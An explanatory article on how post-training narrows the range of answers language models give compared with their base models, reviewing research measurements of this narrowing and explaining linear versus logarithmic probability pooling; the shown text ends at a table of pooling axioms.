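# What is lost when an AI assistant gives one answer in place of many

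## What does it mean to turn many answers into one?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, picks one by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and starts again. Because the draw is random, the same model can give different answers to the same question. Developers train these models further to make chatbots such as ChatGPT, and a common side effect is that the answers vary less. An assistant may give one answer every time where the original model gave several. Some of the missing answers were wrong. Others were good, or were the only sign that the model's answers were unreliable, so how much their loss matters depends on which kind they were.

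### How the spread arises

*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through one draw from a toy vocabulary of three words. After "The dog chased", the model's raw scores are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". Raising *e* to each score and dividing by the sum of the results gives probabilities of 66, 24 and 10 percent. Temperature is a number that divides every score before this conversion. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5, "cat" rises to 86 percent; at 2, it falls to 50, with 30 for "ball" and 19 for "car". Near zero, the top-scoring word has practically all the probability, so the draw almost always picks it. Engineers call this greedy decoding.

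*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) points out that dividing all the scores by one number, as temperature does, never changes their order. Temperature can therefore flatten a model's preferences but cannot lift a low-ranked token above a high-ranked one. Very steep preferences hardly flatten at all. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports gaps of more than 14 points between the top two raw scores of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. With a gap that size, a 70/30 split would require a temperature near 17, and the interface allows at most 2.

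A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Given a question, it continues the way documents containing that question tend to continue. Post-training turns it into an assistant. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes the stages for Olmo 3, a family of models with openly released training data. The base model learned from about 6 trillion tokens of text. To make the version that reasons step by step, its developers trained it to imitate about 2.3 million worked answers from two other models, then trained it on about 200,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer, and finally rewarded it for verifiably good answers to about 105,000 prompts. From the imitation stage on, the model is trained towards answers the developers chose, preferred or rewarded, rather than the mix of answers in written text as a whole.

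To see what this does to the answers, one has to count them by meaning rather than wording, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are one answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) draw 50 samples per question at temperature 1, reduce each to a short answer (with a second model's help where the text is free-form), and record the share of samples that give each answer. Those shares are the model's answer distribution. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) instead adds up the probabilities of all sampled wordings with the same meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) notes that plain counting has the practical advantage of not needing access to the model's internal probabilities. Counting does have sampling error, though. With 100 samples, a true share of 60 percent will typically come out between 55 and 65 percent.

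Grouping answers also requires judgment, and people can disagree about the groups. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. In its best-known example, metaphors for time fall into two clusters, the river and the weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected 750 such metaphors from 15 models and had another model label what each one compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5 percent of them and the weaver in 13.6 percent, behind the sculptor and the pickpocket and ahead of many less common comparisons. The metaphors were concentrated, but they did not fall into two clusters.

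In the example used from here on, someone asks a base model the same question 100 times. It answers A 60 times, B 30 times and C 10 times. The assistant trained from that model answers A all 100 times. Narrowing here means this loss of spread, which other authors call mode collapse or diversity collapse.

### Ways of getting from 100 samples to one reply

The method that takes the least computation is to draw one sample and show it. A reader has a 60 percent chance of getting A, and would then learn nothing about B or C. But the split is preserved across readers, since of 100 people who ask, about 60 will get A, 30 will get B and 10 will get C.

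Taking the most common answer gives everybody A. Researchers often use this majority vote on math problems (Karouzos and colleagues take it over 16 samples). It records only which answer won, so a 34/33/33 split would produce the same reply. Greedy decoding can miss the most common answer, though it looks like a shortcut to it. Suppose the base model has six ways of phrasing A, each with a 10 percent chance and each starting with a different word, while B has one phrasing at 30 percent. Greedy decoding then starts with B's first word and ends up answering B, although A is twice as likely.

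Pooling combines probabilities rather than texts. If we treat each of the 100 samples as a forecast that gives its own answer a probability of 1, the average forecast is 60/30/10, which preserves the whole split. If the forecasts instead assign probabilities to several answers, we can take their arithmetic mean (the linear pool) or their geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one (the logarithmic pool), which can give different results. Either way, the result is a set of probabilities, and someone still has to decide what to show the reader.

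The last method is to write a text that blends the samples, and the wording determines what is kept. Writing "A, B or C" keeps the candidates but drops their weights. A compromise between A and B may assert something that no sample contained. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, describe the options for a model asked for the main city of France. It can name Paris, name Paris and attach "75%", or write that it is very sure of Paris, but all three omit the rival answers. It can also write that it is 75 percent sure of Paris but that Toulouse or Marseille is possible, which keeps the rivals and much of the information about weights. Assistants sometimes do something like this unprompted. In the collection by Schaeffer and colleagues, 132 of the 750 replies offered several metaphors to choose from, and 26 of the 37 comparisons in the pool appeared only in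 those lists.

An assistant that gives the same reply 100 times has therefore not necessarily lost the split between answers, because the reply could be "A, with a 60 percent chance; otherwise probably B". A model can also describe a distribution that it fails to sample from. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, it answered A in all 200 calls, but when asked to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 70/30. That is a weak test of knowledge, since the prompt contained the numbers. They also asked the model how the American public had answered 100 survey questions, without giving it the results. One direct description came much closer to the real survey than the pooled answers of 100 simulated respondents. The average distance was 0.22 for the description and 0.46 for the pooled answers, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is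 no overlap.

### Four reasons why samples differ

Whether the reader needed B and C depends on why the base model produced them.

The model may not know the answer. If the question has one right answer and the model is guessing among three, the 40 samples that went to B and C are a warning. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, say that a system in this position should decline to answer or look up the answer. An assistant that just returns A gives the user a guess without the warning.

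The question may also be unclear. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) gives the example "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the film versions of 1982, 1999 and 2014. All three answers can be right, each for a different reader, so the useful reply is to ask which film the reader means. A reader who has the 1999 film in mind but is given the actress from 1982 may never notice that the answer is about a different film. The paper also found that models can classify a question as ambiguous when told to judge it, but rarely indicate the ambiguity when they simply answer it.

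A question can be clear and still have several good answers. Goloburda and colleagues give the example of a request to name an animal that lives in the desert. Any desert animal will do, so a reader who gets the camel every time loses almost nothing. The reader loses more when the answers rest on different values, as with how much an adult child owes an aging parent. A reader who gets only one answer to that question sees one side of a dispute, with no sign that people disagree.

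Finally, B and C may be slips, meaning the model can solve the problem but doesn't do so on every attempt. Nakkiran and colleagues saw this when base models worked through grade-school math problems step by step. The most common answer was almost always right, but it made up well under 100 percent of the samples. Losing this kind of spread only helps, and it is part of what post-training removes. On the same sort of problem, Karouzos and colleagues found that the Olmo base model was right on 56 percent of single attempts and the finished reasoning model on 93 percent, although the base model solved nearly all the problems at least once in 16 tries.

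These cases can't be distinguished from the counts alone, because each can produce the same 60/30/10 split. Goloburda and colleagues wrote three versions of each of 539 questions: one with a single right answer, one with several, and one too vague to answer. They tested 16 measures of uncertainty on five models and scored each measure on how well it picked out the replies to reject, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. Every measure did worse when missing knowledge was not the only source of doubt. The score for the models' own stated confidence fell the most, from 0.61 on the questions with one right answer to 0.26 on those with several.

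The content of the samples is more informative than the count of each answer. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) has a second model read a set of answers and infer the source of the uncertainty from how they disagree. A direct check is to add the missing detail to the question and sample again. The answers should converge if the question was unclear, but clarifying it has little effect if the model lacks the knowledge. Neither method helps when all 100 answers are A, because there is no disagreement to explain.

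### One reader and many

A person who asks a base model a question once sees only one answer, just as an assistant's user does, and that answer may be C. Suppose the base model gives each answer as often as that answer is likely to be right: A 60 percent of the time, B 30 and C 10. An assistant that always gives A is then right 60 percent of the time, while the base model is right only 46 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). Narrowing to one answer is therefore an improvement for a reader who asks once and wants a fact.

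If 100 readers ask the assistant the same question, they all get the same answer. That answer is wrong 40 percent of the time, and comparing answers gives them no reason to doubt it. With the base model, fewer readers are right on average, but some always are, and anyone who asks around will find that the answer is in dispute.

In an experiment reported in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026), people wrote metaphors unaided, with ideas from an AI, or with an AI polishing the explanation of their own idea. Independent judges rated writers who had received AI ideas as more creative, but those writers' metaphors on a given topic were more alike than the unaided ones. Polishing left the variety of the metaphors roughly unchanged. No group used a base model, so the experiment cannot show how much of the similarity comes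 from post-training.

In forecasting, we can calculate how much a group loses when its members make similar errors. Averaging tends to cancel independent errors but not shared ones, so *N* forecasters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth about *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between agents running the same model and 0.40 between agents running different models. Ten agents are therefore worth about 1.4 independent ones in the first case and 2.2 in the second. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a higher correlation, 0.77, between three models of the GPT-4o generation from different companies on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among people. Spiro also tested whether such models had influenced the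 site's human forecasters and found no effect, but the test had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size.

Going back to the base model would not fully fix this. Although its 100 samples are drawn separately, they all come from the same distribution, so if that distribution is biased, their average will be too.

### Scoring a spread

Calibration is agreement between probabilities and results. In the version Nakkiran and colleagues use, a calibrated model's most common answer is right on 70 percent of the questions where it makes up 70 percent of the samples. Sharpness is how concentrated the probabilities are, whether or not the answers are right. The base model in the example puts 60 percent on its leading answer, and the assistant puts 100 percent. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, hold that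 forecasts should be as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. Calibration alone is easy to achieve without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who announces a 30 percent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

Scoring rules reward both qualities at once. The Brier score is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the probability given to an event and *y* is 1 if it happens and 0 if not. Lower is better. A forecast of 60 percent for "A is right" scores 0.16 if A is right and 0.36 if it isn't. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so the same forecast scores 0.51 if A is right and 0.92 if it isn't. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, explain that both rules are proper, which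 means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If A is right with frequency *q*, the expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², which is lowest only when *p* equals *q*.

If a reader takes the assistant's unvarying A as a probability of 100 percent, and A is right 60 percent of the time, that forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.40, compared with 0.24 for the base model's 60 percent. If B and C were only slips and A is always right, the 100 percent forecast scores a perfect 0 and the base model's scores 0.16. The two forecasts score the same when A is right 80 percent of the time. Under the logarithmic score, the 100 percent forecast does better only if A is always right, because it receives an infinite penalty if it fails even once.

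## Do assistants really give narrower answers than base models?

In most measurements so far, assistants give a narrower range of answers than base models, though few go as far as the one in the example, which turned a 60/30/10 split into the same answer every time. How much variety a model loses depends on the task, the training data and what counts as a different answer. On some tasks, much of the lost variety consisted of errors.

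### An early dispute

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, by the pseudonymous writer janus (2022), is one of the first accounts of this narrowing. It compares davinci, an early OpenAI model without assistant training, with text-davinci-002, a version that followed instructions. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 replied almost identically each time that there is no one answer, often assigning more than 99 percent probability to a single next token. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its answers fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97. Raising the temperature to 1.4 hardly changed the replies, and at 1.9 they turned into nonsense.

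janus blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare replies and training rewards the model for the kind they prefer. It then emerged that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002, and janus corrected the post. A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, repeated the number test on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and the preference for 97 was gone. The model that did show the collapse had learned by imitating highly rated answers. Across four prompts, the reply found no consistent pattern in which the base model was the most varied.

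A commenter on the reply was unconvinced, because poems from text-davinci-003 all seemed alike. The commenter suspected that the randomness of the next token was the wrong thing to measure. A model may phrase each step of a story in many ways and still end every story with a wedding party.

### How much spread the Olmo models lost

Karouzos and colleagues measured how much answers varied in wording and meaning at every stage of training. They compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, all with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). One was the base model. Three were successive stages of Think, which reasons step by step, and three were stages of Instruct, which answers directly. The other six went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without imitation or preference pairs. Each version answered every prompt 16 times at a temperature of 0.6. The prompts came from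 15 tasks, including summaries, math, code, stories and contested questions.

To compare meanings, the researchers used another model to convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Their main measure is the average distance between the embeddings of each pair of answers to a prompt. If A, B and C in the running example had nothing in common, the base model would score about 0.55 and the assistant 0. A second measure, the Vendi score, gives the spread as an effective number of different answers. Two unrelated answers given equally often count as 2, and the 60/30/10 split counts as about 2.5.

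Averaged over the tasks, the distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the finished Think model and 0.11 in Instruct. The effective number of answers fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. The table shows how much each stage changed the distance, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Version | Imitation | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Spread retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
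| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct row is easy to misread because that model's imitation stage started from Think, not the base model. Think had already been through its own imitation stage by then, and 62 percent of the spread was gone. The second round of imitation restored some of the lost spread. Karouzos and colleagues think this is because Think had copied answers from only two models, while the new examples came from a wider range of sources. That is plausible, but the new examples also lacked written reasoning and included other kinds of task, and no run changed only the number of source models.

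The models trained by reinforcement learning alone kept most of their spread, but most of them also kept the base model's faults. On grade-school math they were right on 50 to 61 percent of single attempts, compared with 93 percent for Think. A judge model rated their stories no higher than the base model's. The exception was a model trained longer on code, which solved 66.5 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, on a single attempt, up from 1.6 percent for the base model. Its answers there were at least as varied as the base model's, so a large gain in accuracy does not always require a narrower spread.

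The commenter's suspicion about wording was right. On story prompts, a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Sampling still picks at random among phrasings that work equally well, so 16 stories can share few sentences but have much the same plot. By the Vendi score, the base model produced about seven different stories per prompt and the finished models between two and three. The judge still preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time.

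Embeddings can also miss disagreement. Two essays on opposite sides of a question may have similar embeddings because they share a topic and much of their vocabulary. On PRISM, a collection of prompts that includes contested topics, the distance between Think's answers was 78 percent smaller than between the base model's. But Karouzos and colleagues also had a model judge whether pairs of answers contradicted each other, on a scale where 1 is neutral and higher values mean contradiction. The score fell only from 1.09 to 1.04 for Think, and to 0.95 for Instruct. Think was apparently still giving conflicting answers in similar language, though the researchers could not tell whether these reflected a range of views or just incoherence. Either way, a 62 percent loss of distance doesn't mean that 62 percent of the distinct positions disappeared.

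They also tested whether the written reasoning was responsible, since a model that reasons before answering might reach the same conclusion each time. They gave Think an empty reasoning section so that it had to answer immediately. On grade-school math, its accuracy fell from 93 to 75 percent, but its spread barely changed (0.051 with reasoning, 0.052 without). On PRISM, the spread rose only from 0.091 to 0.102. Skipping the reasoning did not undo the way training had changed which answers the model favored.

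Karouzos and colleagues conclude that spread did not recover on any task, but on summaries of Reddit posts the distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got worse: the judge preferred them to the reference summary 12.5 percent of the time, down from 38.2 percent. Some of the recovered variety therefore probably came from bad summaries.

### Wrong answers removed, right answers lost

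Karouzos and colleagues tested whether post-training reduces spread only by removing mistakes, in which case the reduction would be harmless. They used six tasks with answers that a program can check, and measured the spread among all 16 answers and then among only the correct ones. Removing errors reduces the first number but should not change the second.

The result depends on the task. On HumanEval, narrowing among correct answers made up less than 10 percent of the lost spread, so nearly all of it came from eliminating faulty code. On the math tasks the share was 57 to 64 percent, and on IFEval, which tests instructions with checkable requirements on the form of the reply, it was 83 percent. For MBPP, another set of programming exercises, the paper's text gives 38 percent, but its table implies about 65 percent. Between the base model and Think, the spread in that table fell from 0.291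 to 0.089 among all answers and from 0.196 to 0.064 among correct ones.

These percentages don't measure how much a user loses. Correct answers to a math problem all reach the same result, so only the written solutions become less varied, and someone who just wants the result loses nothing. Replies that meet IFEval's requirements can still say many different things, so the lost alternatives were acceptable replies that a user might have preferred. The comparison is also slightly uneven because it needs at least two correct answers to a prompt, which means a weak base model is compared mostly on the problems that are easiest for it.

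If post-training had removed many correct answers, the share of questions with at least one right answer in the 16 attempts should have fallen. On algebra problems, that share rose from 76 percent in the base model to 79 percent in Think, and on geometry problems it rose from 50 to 60 percent. It fell from 28.5 to 19.3 percent on TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to draw out common misconceptions. Single attempts at these questions were rarely right before or after post-training (10.0 and 8.6 percent). So on some TruthfulQA questions, the base model occasionally gave a true answer that Think did not give in 16 attempts.

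On TruthfulQA, a majority vote, which takes the most common of 16 answers, lowered accuracy for all the models because the most common answer was often a misconception. On grade-school math, the vote raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points. It raised Think's by only 0.4 points; Think's 16 answers were nearly always the same and nearly always right.

Narrowing therefore has some benefits, and on some tasks it does more good than harm. But the test requires known correct answers, so it can't separate errors from good alternatives in stories or on contested questions, where losing alternatives is most worrying.

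### When variety is the task

Tests of random choice avoid that difficulty, because the correct spread is known in advance. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta, with four post-trained versions, each in two sizes. They asked each for a random integer from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. The base models' answers were not perfectly even, and 7 was the most common. But the post-trained versions' answers were roughly ten times further from an even spread, and Meta's own assistant version answered 7 most of the time.

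When the models wrote ten numbers in one reply, the overall frequencies became much more even, but the post-trained versions most often gave ten different numbers. Ten random draws from this range most often include three repeats, as did the base models' replies.

West and Potts then had the models play games in which being predictable is a disadvantage. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent could see the model's probabilities and always countered its most likely move. A random player breaks even against this opponent. The larger base model lost 15 more rounds per hundred than it won. The version trained only by imitation lost 21 more, and the other post-trained versions lost 34 to 50 more. In a hiding game, a random player would win 71 more rounds per hundred than it lost. The base model came out 51 ahead, the imitation-only version 6 ahead, and the others at least 30 behind.

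Every number and every move was a valid answer, so the narrowing removed no errors and was simply a loss. It is easy to remedy in practice, because any programming language can produce random numbers. The games matter more as a sign of what happens when a model has to be unpredictable without such a tool.

### Likeness between models, and compared with people

Other research compares assistants from different companies with each other, rather than with their own base models. *Artificial Hivemind* collected 50 replies from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests taken from real users' conversations. In 79 percent of cases, a model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical embeddings. The average similarity between replies from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

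Those numbers are far above the 0.1 to 0.2 for random pairs of replies, but such pairs usually answer different requests. The paper now describes that figure as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues compared replies that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. A typical pair still had a similarity of about 0.7, and 20 to 32 percent of pairs were above 0.8. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same request. This doesn't account for all of it, because pairs in the original study were above 0.8 two to three times as often. Neither figure can be used to measure how much post-training contributed, since neither comes from base models.

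*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoided embeddings by asking models for single words. The first version, in July 2026, covered 44 models. By October the census covered 105, from more than twenty developers, and most of them had answered 96 requests such as "Name a tree" eight times each. Oak made up 95 percent of the trees named. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80 percent of responses. When asked simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46 percent of the time.

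People also have favorites, so Parikh compared 20 categories with a survey in which American students had listed examples of each. On average, the most common answer made up 69 percent of the models' answers but only 36 percent of the students' first answers. For trees, only 31 percent of the students began with oak. Pooling eight answers from each model might have exaggerated the gap, but it remained when each model was counted once. In the 14 categories where this was possible, the most common answer made up 75 percent of the models' answers and 34 percent of the students'. The students' answers were more concentrated than the models' in only two categories, occupations (by one percentage point) and countries (where two thirds of the students named the United States).

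Reasoning mattered more here than in the Olmo experiment. Of 25 models that let users switch reasoning off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on. But Parikh measured how far a model's answers differed from other models' answers, and that difference can grow without the model's own answers becoming more varied.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, simulated 150 people with each model and asked every simulated person twice which color goes with each of 199 words. Their score is high when answers differ more between people than between one person's two attempts. Real people scored 15.82, and no model reached that. Models with preference training scored about 0.5 lower than their counterparts without it, so preference training explains only a small part of the gap between models and people.

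However, most of the counterparts had already learned to follow instructions by imitation, so they were not base models, and the experiment does not measure any variety lost at that stage. The researchers excluded the one true base model because it gave too many invalid answers. Preference training also did not always reduce variety. In the pair built on Google's Gemma, the preference-trained model was no less varied than its counterpart when the researchers raised the temperature.

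### Which stage is responsible?

Research since janus started the dispute has not identified a single training stage as the cause. Parikh scored the training stages of several open models by how often they gave the most common answer among the 105 models. The largest Olmo model, with 32 billion parameters, gave that answer 23 percent of the time as a base model, 54 percent after imitation, 58 percent after preference training and 57 percent after reinforcement learning. This suggests that imitation is the main cause, as does the Think model's 62 percent loss. But in West and Potts's games, the imitation-only version was usually the closest to the base model, and the versions with further training did worse. Murthy and colleagues also found a loss from preference training, beyond that from imitation.

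Some of this conflict arises because a stage can only remove spread that earlier stages have left. Preference training reduced Instruct's spread by 23 percent but Think's by only 4 percent, because Think had little left. The two models ended up with almost the same spread. So the size of a stage's effect in one model is a poor guide to its effect in another. Part of the drop at the imitation stage may also not be meaningful narrowing. A base model given "Name a tree" may continue with something that isn't an answer. Learning to answer removes those continuations, so the later stages start from a model that already answers.

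To get around this, Parikh examined the probabilities that base models assigned to about six popular answers in each category. The answer that later dominated among assistants already ranked first in 56 to 68 percent of categories, compared with 17 percent expected by chance. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, imitation didn't raise that proportion, but it increased the average probability on the favorite from 44 to 58 percent. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) reached a similar view in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* by varying the imitation data. They found that the data could reveal or amplify a model's convergence on an answer but not introduce it, and that prompting alone could make a base model converge much as an assistant does.

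If that holds in general, an assistant's single answer is usually one that its base model already favored, as in the example, where the assistant kept A. But there are exceptions. For example, text-davinci-002 favored 97 and davinci did not, although davinci was probably not its direct ancestor. The large Olmo base model never gave "serendipity" in 199 valid answers to "Pick a word", but after imitation it was the most common answer, at 14 percent. Parikh searched the imitation data and found a simulated tool for picking random words, which returned "serendipity" most often.

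## How does averaging probabilities differ from averaging log-odds?

To judge what an assistant's single answer leaves out, we need to know what a fair summary of many answers would look like. Since at least the 1960s, statisticians have studied a version of this problem in which they combine several experts' probabilities for the same outcomes. The two standard methods are the linear pool, which averages probabilities, and the logarithmic pool, which averages log-odds. They often give similar results, but they differ most when the experts disagree sharply. In that case, averaging probabilities keeps the disagreement, while averaging log-odds can produce a confident forecast that no expert would have made.

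### The two formulas

Both methods give each expert a weight, and the weights add up to one. For an outcome *x*, the linear pool is the weighted average of the experts' probabilities:

*p*(*x*) = *w*₁ *p*₁(*x*) + *w*₂ *p*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ *p*ₙ(*x*)

The logarithmic pool averages the logarithms instead:

log *p*(*x*) = *w*₁ log *p*₁(*x*) + *w*₂ log *p*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ log *p*ₙ(*x*) + *k*

The constant *k* is the same for every outcome and makes the probabilities add up to one. With two equally weighted experts, the combined probability of each outcome is the square root of the product of their probabilities, rescaled by *k*.

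Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives an example with two weather forecasters. One gives sun, cloud and rain probabilities of 60, 36 and 4 percent, and the other gives 75, 5 and 20. The linear pool is 67.5, 20.5 and 12. The logarithmic pool is easiest to calculate from the forecasts' ratios, 15:9:1 and 15:1:4. Multiplying these term by term and taking square roots gives 15:3:2, or 75, 15 and 10 percent. The logarithmic pool gives sun the same probability as the more confident forecaster does, because cloud and rain each had one forecaster who thought them unlikely.

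For a yes-or-no event, the logarithmic pool averages the experts' log-odds. The odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 25 percent means odds of 1 to 3. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, imagine a meteorologist estimating how likely a hurricane is to hit Miami. Three equally trusted weather models give 10, 25 and 70 percent. Averaging these probabilities, which is the linear pool, gives 35 percent. The log-odds are −2.20, −1.10 and 0.85, and their average of −0.82 converts back to about 31 percent. The result is lower because log-odds stretch the scale near 0 and 1. Going from 10 percent to 1 percent changes the log-odds about as much as going from 23 percent to 77 percent.

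This scale is used because evidence adds up on it. By Bayes' rule, each independent piece of evidence moves a person's log-odds up or down by a fixed amount. As Neyman explains, the logarithmic pool is therefore what someone would believe after receiving the average of the experts' evidence. If the experts have seen different things, adding their evidence may make more sense than averaging it, which is the idea behind extremizing (pushing the pooled probability further from the starting point).

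Both pools are easy to apply to language models. Averaging two models' raw scores for the next token gives the logarithmic pool of their predictions. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) point out in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* that this holds for any network that converts raw scores into probabilities as language models do. They compare the linear pool to a random dictatorship, in which a lottery picks one member to decide each time.

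### One expert's veto

Suppose one expert gives an event a probability of 0.1 percent and another gives it 50 percent. Averaging their probabilities (the linear pool) gives about 25 percent, while averaging their log-odds (the logarithmic pool) gives about 3 percent. If the first expert lowers their estimate to 0.0001 percent, the linear pool hardly changes, but the logarithmic pool falls to 0.1 percent. If the first expert says exactly zero, the logarithmic pool is zero even if the other expert thinks the event is nearly certain.

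Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, defend this behavior for calibrated experts. A calibrated expert who gives an event 0.1 percent must have strong evidence against it, while one who gives it 50 percent may simply have no evidence. Neyman illustrates this with a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert has looked under bed 1 and seen nothing, so she gives the beds 0.04, 49.98 and 49.98 percent. The other has looked under bed 2 and seen nothing, so he gives them 49.98, 0.04 and 49.98 percent. Anyone who knew what both had seen would be nearly sure the monster was under bed 3. The logarithmic pool gives bed 3 a probability of 94.6 percent, and the linear pool gives it only 49.98 percent.

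Because one confident expert can pull the logarithmic pool close to zero, the pool scores badly when that expert is wrong. Suppose the forecasts are 0.1 percent and 50 percent and the event happens. The linear pool's logarithmic score is then 1.4 and the logarithmic pool's is 3.5 (lower is better). If the lower forecast is 0.0001 percent instead, the logarithmic pool's score is 6.9, and it grows without limit as that forecast approaches zero. Without calibration, one disastrous forecast can do more damage than any later success can make up for, so Neyman and Roughgarden had to assume the experts were calibrated when they designed a method for learning their weights.

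If we treat each of the 100 samples in the running example as a forecast of 100 percent for its own answer, the linear pool keeps the 60/30/10 split. The logarithmic pool is undefined, because every answer gets a zero, and so a veto, from at least one sample. To avoid the zeros, we can have each sample give its own answer 98 percent and the two others 1 percent each, which makes the linear pool 59/30/11 and the logarithmic pool 74/19/7. If each sample gives its own answer 99.98 percent, the linear pool returns to 60/30/10, but the logarithmic pool becomes 93/6/1. As the samples become more certain, the logarithmic pool approaches a majority vote, which puts everything on A.

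### A compromise that nobody holds

The difference is clearest when the outcome is a number. Suppose one expert expects tomorrow to be 2 degrees colder than usual and another expects it to be 2 degrees warmer. Each forecast is a normal distribution with a variance of 1, so each expert is about 68 percent sure their estimate is within a degree of the actual temperature.

The linear pool has two peaks, near −2 and 2. Its variance is 5, of which 1 comes from the experts' own uncertainty and 4 from the distance between the experts and their shared average. Like each expert, it gives only a 16 percent probability to temperatures within a degree of normal.

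To get the logarithmic pool, we average the exponents of the two curves:

−(*x* + 2)²/4 − (*x* − 2)²/4 = −*x*²/2 − 2

The term −*x*²/2 describes a bell curve centered on 0 with a variance of 1. So the pool assigns a 68 percent probability to temperatures within a degree of normal, a range that both experts considered unlikely. The pooled distribution is as narrow as either expert's.

Only the −2 at the end reflects the experts' disagreement, and rescaling removes it. Before rescaling, the area under the combined curve is *e*⁻², or about 0.14, whereas it would be 1 if the experts had agreed. If they had predicted −10 and 10, the area would have been *e*⁻⁵⁰, but the rescaled pool would have been the same. A reader who sees only the logarithmic pool can't tell whether it came from two experts who both expected a normal day or from two who were sure the day wouldn't be normal.

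A pooled opinion that lies between the individual ones can still be the right answer. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, consider two people who are estimating how often a coin lands heads and start with no preference among the possible values. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 heads in 100 different tosses. The linear pool of their opinions has two peaks. The logarithmic pool has a single peak at 50 percent, as would the opinion of someone who had seen all 200 tosses. But the logarithmic pool is somewhat too wide, because it in effect discards half of the data and matches the opinion of someone who had seen 50 heads in 100 tosses.

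This only works if both people tossed the same coin. Two samples of 100 tosses from one coin would almost never differ by 40 heads, which is more than five times the typical difference. In practice, it would be better to ask whether they tossed different coins, and only the linear pool gives a reason to do so.

A compromise can also suit everybody if the probabilities describe aims rather than beliefs. Lee and colleagues let the pool decide how often each outcome happens, and rate the result for each member by the average logarithm of that member's own probabilities. Suppose two friends often eat out, and each would choose Thai food 75 percent of the time if deciding alone. One would choose pizza 24.5 percent of the time and sushi 0.5 percent, and the other the reverse. The logarithmic pool gives Thai food 91 percent and the others about 4 percent each, and both friends rate it above choosing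 alone. Lee and colleagues prove that everybody can gain this way only if there are at least three outcomes, and that a linear pool can never make one member better off without making another worse off.

### What the axioms settle

One way to choose a pooling rule is to list the properties, or axioms, that a good one should have. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) discusses three of these axioms in detail.

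| Axiom | What it requires | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | If all experts give the same probabilities for everything, so does the pool | Yes | Yes |
| Eventwise independence | The pooled probability of an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event | Yes | No |
| External Bayesianity | If everyone learns the same new fact, it makes no difference whether they update before or after pooling | No | Yes |

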